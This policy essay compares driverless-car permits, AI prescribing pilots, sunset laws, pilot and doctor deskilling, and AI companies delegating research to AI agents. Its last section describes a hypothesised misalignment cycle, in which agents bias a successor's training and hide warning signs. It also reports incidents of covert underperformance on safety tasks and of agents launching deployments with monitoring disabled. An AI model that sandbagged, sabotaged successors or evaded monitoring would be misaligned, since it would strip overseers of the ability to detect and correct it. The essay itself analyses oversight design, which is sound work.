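Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received its permit in 2018 to test cars without a driver. It won approval in 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

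A year later, on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). A week after the ban, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

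Waymo's overall record was good. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders might choose a different comparison, but a modest correction would not close that gap. The ban was still reasonable, because an average over mostly ordinary driving is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway. Because the cars share software, they are also more likely than human drivers to misread a closure in the same way, and they can keep doing so until someone changes the program.

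California could act quickly partly because police officers saw the problem themselves, so nobody had to find a pattern in months of data or prove that the software had injured anyone. The permit system also gave the state something to withdraw, since Waymo needs permission from both agencies to run its service and either one can restrict it. The state could also bar Waymo from freeways while letting it operate elsewhere, which was less disruptive than a complete ban.

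Above all, people could still get around by taking a slower route, driving themselves or calling a human driver. If most of the region's taxi drivers had found other work and most residents had sold their cars, a total ban would have stranded many residents, and officials might have waited until someone got hurt before imposing one.

Regulators have a harder time when the company controls the evidence. Staged permits reward a clean record, which gives companies an incentive to hide a bad one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of initially failing to disclose the dragging.

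Medical mistakes are also easier to miss than a driverless car in a closed lane, which a passing police officer in California could see. If an AI keeps renewing a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys, the harm may appear months later, and the patient's doctor may blame the disease. Utah therefore has to rely on monthly reports and audits to find such mistakes.

### Permission that lapses and permission that lasts

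Both Utah and California can withdraw permission. Utah's agreements also end after 12 months unless the office extends them, so the AI loses its authority if officials do nothing. A California deployment permit continues until the state suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up.

The default matters even more when several institutions have to agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the House, the Senate and the president each have a 50% chance of wanting to keep some power, independently of one another. If the power lapses unless they renew it, all three must want to keep it, and it survives 12.5% of the time. If it continues unless they repeal it, all three must want to end it, and it survives 87.5% of the time. (This ignores Congress's ability to override a veto.)

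Lawmakers often renew expiring powers. The USA Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. One of the other two, section 215, let investigators obtain business records. Congress extended it nine times between 2005 and 2019, sometimes for only a few weeks.

Four of those extensions, between 2009 and 2011, came while the National Security Agency was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public and many lawmakers did not know about the program, so each deadline forced a vote without an informed debate. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, a government oversight board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

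The deadline then became useful in June 2015, when Section 215 lapsed for about a day and Congress revived it only in a law that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020. The House and the Senate each passed a bill to renew it, but they could not agree on one text, and President Donald Trump threatened a veto. The power therefore ended by default, although investigators could still use it in cases that had begun before the deadline.

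This is one case, and surveillance powers may be unusually hard to give up, because no politician wants to be blamed for the next attack. American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. From 1976, 36 states passed laws that would close state agencies unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen had repealed or suspended these laws. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of time and money, and most of them survived. Texas kept its system and has abolished or merged more than 90 agencies since 1977, though it has renewed many more.

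An expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to take power back and makes supporters present their case, but it does not guarantee that anyone will take the power back. Reviewers also need some evidence from sources other than the people who want the renewal. The same is true of the expiring permissions that Santander's researchers proposed for banks' AI agents.

Utah's first renewal came due in October 2026, when Doctronic's original term ended. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November, so the office had presumably extended it. The office says a pilot can have at most two 12-month extensions. After three years, legislators would have to change the law or let the service end. This cap is a stronger limit than the yearly renewal because the office cannot waive it.

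### What a good record can miss

Staged permits relax human review after a run of good results, but a few hundred cases cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose Nolla's AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. There would be about a 61% chance of no such mistake among the first 500 patients, so the AI would probably reach the last step before the problem appeared.

The lighter review that follows might not find the mistake either. If the AI then treated 100 patients a week, it would make one dangerous mistake every ten weeks on average. Physicians checking a random 10% of cases would find one every 100 weeks on average, and the permit lasts only 52. They might learn of a mistake sooner if a patient complained, but many patients would not know that the AI was at fault.

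Driverless cars have a much longer record, but even that is short for judging the risk of deaths. The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's analysis covers about that distance, but the company has updated its software many times over those miles, so part of the record comes from versions no longer in use. Shajari's approach would call for checking whether the old evidence still applies after an important update. A permit could similarly return the AI to an earlier stage after a major change, although companies might then delay updates that make it safer.

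A good record also doesn't show how much people depend on the AI, and that dependence grows as the AI succeeds. Doctronic argued in its proposal that 24 of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. The shortage is a good reason to try the service, since patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, but it would also make the service hard to end. If clinics hired fewer people because the AI handled renewals, patients would have nowhere to get them when the permit lapsed, and doctors might be out of practice at handling them.

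Competition between states adds to the pressure. Within Utah, each company needs its own agreement, so it cannot get ahead of a careful rival by skipping the first step. But Doctronic plans to expand to other states, and Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programs, so a company that finds Utah too strict could start elsewhere. In October 2026, Utah approved three more health pilots, all of which could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The federal government could set a common minimum, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

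Before renewing a permit, states could measure how much people depend on the AI service as well as how safe it is. Utah could ask how many patients have another way to renew their prescriptions and how long they would wait. It could also pause the service in one county for a week, with advance warning and with doctors on call for urgent cases. If patients could not get their medicine that week, the state would know it needed to hire staff or train pharmacists before it could safely let the permit lapse.

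## Pilots and doctors: keeping human skills in use

Any limit on an AI's authority, including Utah's prescribing permits, works only if someone can do the AI's job when the limit takes effect. The right to override a system is of little use to someone who can no longer do the task or judge whether the system is doing it well.

Deskilling, the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task, is not always harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 cases and a doctor catches 80% of its mistakes. Two mistakes per 1,000 cases then reach patients. If the doctor gets out of practice and catches only 40%, that number rises to six. But if the AI also improves to one mistake in 300 cases, the number falls back to two, and patients are no worse off while the AI works as usual. The lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable, when it starts making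 a new kind of mistake, or when people want to take the task back from it.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The speed readings came back within about a minute and a stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognized the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

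The crew had complete authority over the aircraft throughout. French investigators found that the two copilots, who were flying while the captain rested, had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude. Automation was not the only cause. The stall warning, for example, stopped when the plane became extremely slow and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

### Which skills fade

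In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 working airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with some of its automation switched off.

The pilots could still steer, although only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the display that shows where to steer turned off. When the pilots flew toward an airport without these aids, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

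The pilots had more trouble working out where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing with no significant error. Four pilots failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then blocked the simulated airspeed sensors, much as ice had done on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 got close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Fourteen correctly responded by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times.

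Attention may explain part of this. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When they flew on autopilot, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without aids. The pilots whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors, though this may be because weaker pilots are more easily distracted. Casner and colleagues suggest that people can keep their reasoning skills if they actively follow what the automation does, but doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

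The study was small and lacked an earlier test of the same pilots for comparison. It also made flying harder than usual, because the copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes, and the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, an old method that none of them practiced. But a 1971 experiment had found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognize abnormal situations. The pattern is discouraging for human oversight of AI, which depends mostly on noticing that something is wrong and working out why.

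### What American airlines must do

Airline pilots get little practice flying by hand on real flights. At three large airlines, they did so for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has urged airlines to maintain pilots' manual flying skills since 2013, when it issued an alert reporting "an increase in manual handling errors" (described in AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*). A second FAA alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand in suitable conditions, and occasionally an entire flight. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that every pilot should be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft".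 None of this guidance is binding, and the FAA designed a survey, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to find out what airlines had done about the 2017 alert.

That alert advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for them. The advisory committee behind it knew of no evidence for any particular number, according to the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9*. A quota could also push pilots to fly by hand in bad weather or heavy traffic to meet it before the month ends. But an airline can follow advice to "encourage" manual flying without any pilot doing more of it.

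The binding rules mostly concern simulators. American airlines must use them to train pilots to handle stalls, slow flight and unreliable airspeed readings. Pilots must also pass regular proficiency checks and make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, but that quota doesn't set a minimum amount of manual flying. The World Economic Forum essay on oversight recommends that other professions copy pilots, who it says "must regularly fly without autopilot". American airline pilots are encouraged to do this on real flights but have no general obligation to.

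Simulators are also the only practical place to rehearse an emergency like Air France 447's. Jets at normal cruising heights may pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another, so crews normally leave the autopilot on to hold their altitude.

### One pilot or two

Regulators can also keep skilled people available by requiring a minimum number of pilots in the cockpit. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet and every airliner with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. Long flights therefore carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting.

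Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, according to EASA's study of the idea. Airlines would then need one or two fewer pilots on long flights. Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough, and that new equipment and training could address the remaining risks.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot would be as safe as flying with two, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). Its five concerns were detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks. EASA will now concentrate on new technology for two-pilot cockpits, where the equipment can be shown to work before anyone considers removing a pilot.

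The regulator found the evidence on single-pilot flying insufficient, but did not conclude that the practice is more dangerous. The rule stays in place because the burden of proof falls on those who want a smaller crew. It also binds every European airline, so none can undercut the others by using smaller crews.

In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every flight deck. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a union leader calls the manufacturers' plan "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and Air France 447 crashed with two pilots at the controls, so a second person does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. But a second pilot can take over if the other collapses, a risk that manual flying practice does not address. Junior pilots also learn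 by working beside senior ones, so cutting crews might leave fewer well-prepared captains in ten years.

Regulators can also allow smaller crews on the condition that pilots get extra training, but someone has to check the training. The FAA used to grant exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two. It withdrew them in September 2026 because a review found "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions, according to Godlewski (2026), *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. Two aviation groups questioned the decision and asked to see the data (Ryan (2026), *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

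### Doctors after AI arrives

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the system on some days and not on others, at random. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and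 the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI.

The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. The two clinics with the highest rates before AI also had the largest drops, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. Doctors found the same number of advanced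 adenomas, which matter most for preventing cancer, per examination as before.

The examinations with AI are harder to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without AI in the same months and 28.4% before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already got worse. Something else in those months, such as the change in patients, could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

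Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems too short to erase skills built over decades. The doctors may instead have grown used to the AI's help and paid less attention without it. This would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would affect patients just as much in the meantime.

### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

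| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after AI than before. The results for experienced doctors are consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as in Poland. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge, because several performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

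The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once the AI is gone. If so, taking over after a sudden failure would be riskiest at the start, when a pilot's performance matters most.

*Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling in medicine is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is limited, and no study has followed doctors who have used AI for most of their careers.

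Trainees face a different problem, since they may never learn the skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) discusses an editorial that warned that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the AI was removed. But AI could also help trainees learn well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

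### What practice costs and who pays

Doctors could keep their skills by working without AI on some patients, but those patients might get worse care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

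Suppose a rule required 10% of mammograms to each be read by two radiologists without AI. If 100,000 women attended screening and 700 had cancer, about 70 of the cancers would be in that 10%. Radiologists would find about 56 of these with AI and about 52 without it, so the rule would leave four or five more cancers undetected at screening. It would also increase radiologists' reading work by about 8% compared with using AI for everyone.

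The health system would pay for the extra work, and the women in the reserved group would bear the medical risk. The size of that risk is uncertain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI in the Swedish trial, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit would go mostly to other patients if the AI later failed.

If only one hospital reserved cases for doctors to read without AI, it would find fewer cancers than its neighbors and spend more, so it would have good reason to stop. A national rule would remove that disadvantage. Patients who could afford it might still go to a private clinic that used AI for everyone, which would leave the risk of a missed cancer to patients who couldn't.

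A cheaper way to practice on mammograms is for two radiologists to read the reserved scans without help and record their findings. The AI could then check the same scans before anyone told the patients their results. No woman would lose the benefit of AI, and the hospital would pay only for the extra reading time. The practice might be less realistic, though, because the radiologists would know the AI was going to check the scans. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Radiologists could avoid this problem by practicing on old scans with known outcomes, which, like a flight simulator, put nobody at risk.

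Colonoscopy is a harder case, because finding a growth depends on how the doctor moves the camera, and doctors cannot learn that from a recording. Limiting the use of AI there can also mean finding fewer growths. Calafiore reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at American veterans' clinics that received AI, while it fell slightly at clinics that did not.

### Quotas, tests, rotation and drills

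The main remedies differ in how firmly rules require them and in how well they have worked:

| Remedy | Is it binding? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice quota | Not for manual flying in the US, though airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings every 90 days | The FAA's advisers knew of no support for a specific number of hours |
| Recurrent training and tests | Yes, for US airline pilots | In Casner's study, pilots who had practiced instrument failures handled them no better |
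| Rotation between working with and without AI | No; the Polish clinics alternated for a trial | Detection without AI still fell |
| Drills with the system off | Partly; US airlines must train pilots to fly by hand in simulators, but manual practice on real flights is voluntary | Promising when the drills are unpredictable |

The Polish result is a particular problem for rotation and quotas. After AI was introduced, the doctors still performed 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than any realistic quota would provide, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. It might have been lower still if they had used AI every day, but the study had no such group. If the problem was attention rather than lost skill, more practice might not fix it.

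The type of practice may matter more than the amount. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would explain why the training did not help. In a 2018 simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 pilots practiced handling control problems. Those who faced varied problems without warning later did better in a surprise test than those who had practiced a predictable series. The experiment was short and did not show how long the benefit lasts.

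Manual recovery worked after the 2015 attack in Ukraine partly because the task was physical and the crews understood it. Supervising an AI is closer to the task that many of Casner's pilots failed, so drills should include finding the fault as well as operating the controls. A hospital could switch off its AI without notice during a practice session with old scans, or let it make a subtle mistake and see whether the radiologists catch it.

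The World Economic Forum essay proposes that oversight rules require a "demonstrated ability to override the system". A regulator could make the AI's authority depend on this ability. If too many of a hospital's radiologists failed an unaided test, the hospital would have to use the AI less until they had retrained. Neglecting its staff's skills would then lose the hospital money instead of saving it. The pass mark should reflect what radiologists achieved before they had AI. If it rose with the AI's performance, eventually no radiologist would pass, and the hospital would have nobody who was allowed to take over.

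## AI companies: handing AI research to AI

At AI companies, AI agents now do much of the work of building their successors. A flaw in one generation can therefore end up in the next, and in every hospital, bank and army that uses the new system. An AI that a hospital uses to look for tumors can miss one, but it has no influence over the system that will replace it.

### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

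Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, use "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to AI agents, including doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Handoff is complete once agents do all of this with no person involved. Leading AI companies expect this to happen in 2027 or 2028.

This matters most if the agents are misaligned. AI agents already help companies choose the text a new model learns from, reward it for good answers and test the result. A misaligned agent could choose text that teaches the next model the agent's aims, reward answers that reflect those aims, and leave warning signs out of its summary of the tests. The next model could then do the same to its successor, and might be better at hiding it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

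Weaker testing would make such a cycle much more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new model has a 5% chance of picking up a dangerous flaw that it would pass on. If tests catch 90% of these flaws, there is about a 5% chance that at least one gets through in ten generations. If people leave the testing to agents that share the new model's blind spots, and the tests catch only half of the flaws, the chance rises to about 22%.

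Pistillo and colleagues present the full cycle as an illustration rather than an observed event, and a flaw might disappear when a company changes its training methods. But there is some evidence for parts of the cycle. They cite an OpenAI incident report, "Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks". In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Britain's AI Security Institute simulates models helping with safety research inside a company, because misconduct there could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. Testing a finished model just before release may be too late. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor long before the public can use it.

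### Doing the work

The main public figures come from Anthropic and describe its own model, Claude:

| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 90% in November 2026 | Code that Anthropic merges, or accepts into its shared codebase | Who decided what to build |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level request | Who may approve or stop the work |
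| Human safety review | About 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | Records of agents' work that AI monitors mark as potentially harmful and people then read | Employees' checks on the work they requested |
| Idle time | About 80% | The part of Claude sessions spent waiting for human input | Whether the wait delays a project |

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not quality.

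The 26% figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 ("AI leads"), it completes most of the task, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at level 3 or above, and none of the work the company measured was at level 5.

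To produce these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to judge how independently Claude works. Outsiders could check for bias by rating a sample of the tasks. Still, only a very large error could explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

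Leading a task is different from having authority over it. A junior lawyer may draft an entire contract while a partner decides whether the firm sends it. Pistillo and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary when they interpret the rise to 26% as companies increasingly handing off "safety assessments and deployment decisions". In the body of their report, they write that people still make the major decisions, and level 4 by definition leaves approval to people. The figure measures how much of the work AI does and is little evidence of who could stop a bad project.

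### Reviewing the work

AI agents produce far more than people can read. About 30,000 of them were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 88 hours they generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read full time. Nobody needed to read it all, because a computer could check the finished proof. But computers can't verify in this way that a new model is safe to release, so someone has to weigh the evidence.

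At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. AI then filters and summarizes these further, and people review about 50 of the most serious. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most one in a million of all transcripts.

These figures cover only dedicated safety reviews. Engineers also look at the work they ask Claude to do, so people see far more than one transcript in a million. But engineers mainly want to know whether the code works, and may not notice an agent that does the job while also pursuing something else.

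Fifty reviews a week might be enough if the monitors reliably rank the worst cases first. But if 200 transcripts in one week showed serious misconduct, even a perfect ranking would leave 150 unread. Outsiders cannot tell how good the ranking is, because Anthropic has not extensively evaluated how well AI summarizes flagged transcripts and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

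Handing some review to AI can still make the work safer. Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. However, a model that reviews the work of another copy of itself may make the same mistakes.

Stopping a problem can take much longer than noticing it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to end the run. A large number of alerts could slow the response much more. If an incident set off 5,000 alerts, reviewers who handled 50 a week would need nearly two years to read them. A company would work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether it could work fast enough.

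### Who decides

Companies have delegated decisions to AI less than they have delegated work or review. Some decisions set the direction of research, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run. Others authorize a major step, such as an expensive training run or a release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the higher-level direction, and senior decision-makers such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees authorize the major steps.

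AI has begun to choose the direction of research on a small scale. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

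Anthropic also examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. The best model of April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. These percentages overstate Claude's advantage, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. But the improvement between models suggests that people's advantage in choosing what to try is shrinking.

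People can lose influence over decisions that are formally theirs, like the analysts who sided with their AI agent on 86% of choices. If Claude drafts three research plans and the chief scientist picks one, Claude has already ruled out every other plan.

No leading company appears to have published a list of decisions it will never delegate to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have policies that assign major decisions to named officers or committees, but a company can rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In a November 2 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company did not specify which decisions.

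A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer stated the aim more firmly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that the company "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI designing and building its own successors. But "oversight" could mean anything from approving each training run to reading a weekly summary, so this is not yet a promise about any particular decision.

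Executives' denials are no more specific. In November, Axios cited unnamed sources who said a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected this account. Mowshowitz points out that AI will obviously get some decision-making power, since anyone who uses a programming agent already delegates some. He criticizes most AI companies for knowing that a full handover is unwanted but having no better plan.

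A list of decisions reserved for humans could be short. Good candidates include releasing a model, starting a very large training run and reducing the monitoring of agents, because mistakes in these decisions are hard to reverse. A release or a training run is a single, identifiable event, like a nuclear launch. A reduction in monitoring is harder to define, because an employee may be able to cause one by adding an exception to a filter's settings.

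### Why companies delegate

The simplest reason to delegate research to AI is that more gets done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring large benefits in science and health care, but also warns that people could lose control.

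Delegation may also help safety research, since people working alone could fall behind as models improve. According to 杨, safety work used about 12% of the computing for AI-led research at Anthropic in one week of July, compared with 6% for AI research overall. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic cautions that safety research generally needs less computing than training a leading model, so these shares do not measure the company's total effort on safety.

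Waiting for people also slows projects down, though probably by less than the idle time in each session suggests. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic study which found that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. Without the wait, a session would take a fifth of the time, and by Amdahl's law the wait will take up a growing share of each session as Claude gets faster. But an engineer may keep ten sessions open and attend to one, or leave a session open overnight, without delaying the project. People also spend part of the wait thinking about what to do next, so removing it would remove some of the human judgment.

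The nonprofit evaluator METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much faster Anthropic's research had become, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is less informative about tasks that depend on judgment. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. AI was mostly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

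A doubling is far less than the eightfold rise in code, and less than the fourfold gain in output that the median respondent reported in a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers. The three figures cover different periods and measure different things, but they are consistent with human judgment and the supply of computing still holding back much of the progress.

In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's assessment of this risk. It found that a staff survey in the company's February report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. It also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, which seems to have happened by October.

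Competition makes delay look even riskier. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". An AI company may therefore believe that if it falls behind, it will never get the chance to catch up, unlike a bank that is slow to automate payments. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", observing that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organizations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goals.

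### What companies would have to disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a common reporting standard. Companies would disclose:

- which major decisions they reserve for people
- what share of deliberately flawed AI proposals for those decisions people reject
- every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

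A company could easily produce the list, which would show whether it had reserved anything. Employees and journalists could then hold the company to specific promises.

Testing people's judgment with flawed proposals would be harder. The method suits a bank officer who signs 400 payments a day, but an AI company might release only ten models a year. If testers submitted the 59 flawed proposals needed for a reliable result in one year, executives would see about six fake releases for every real one and would soon learn to expect them. A company could instead test people on smaller decisions, such as approving experiments, but people may take more care over a release.

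A company can report a breach only if someone notices it, and OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A company could also keep its number of breaches low by reserving very few decisions for humans. Readers would therefore have to compare companies' lists of reserved decisions before comparing their breach records.

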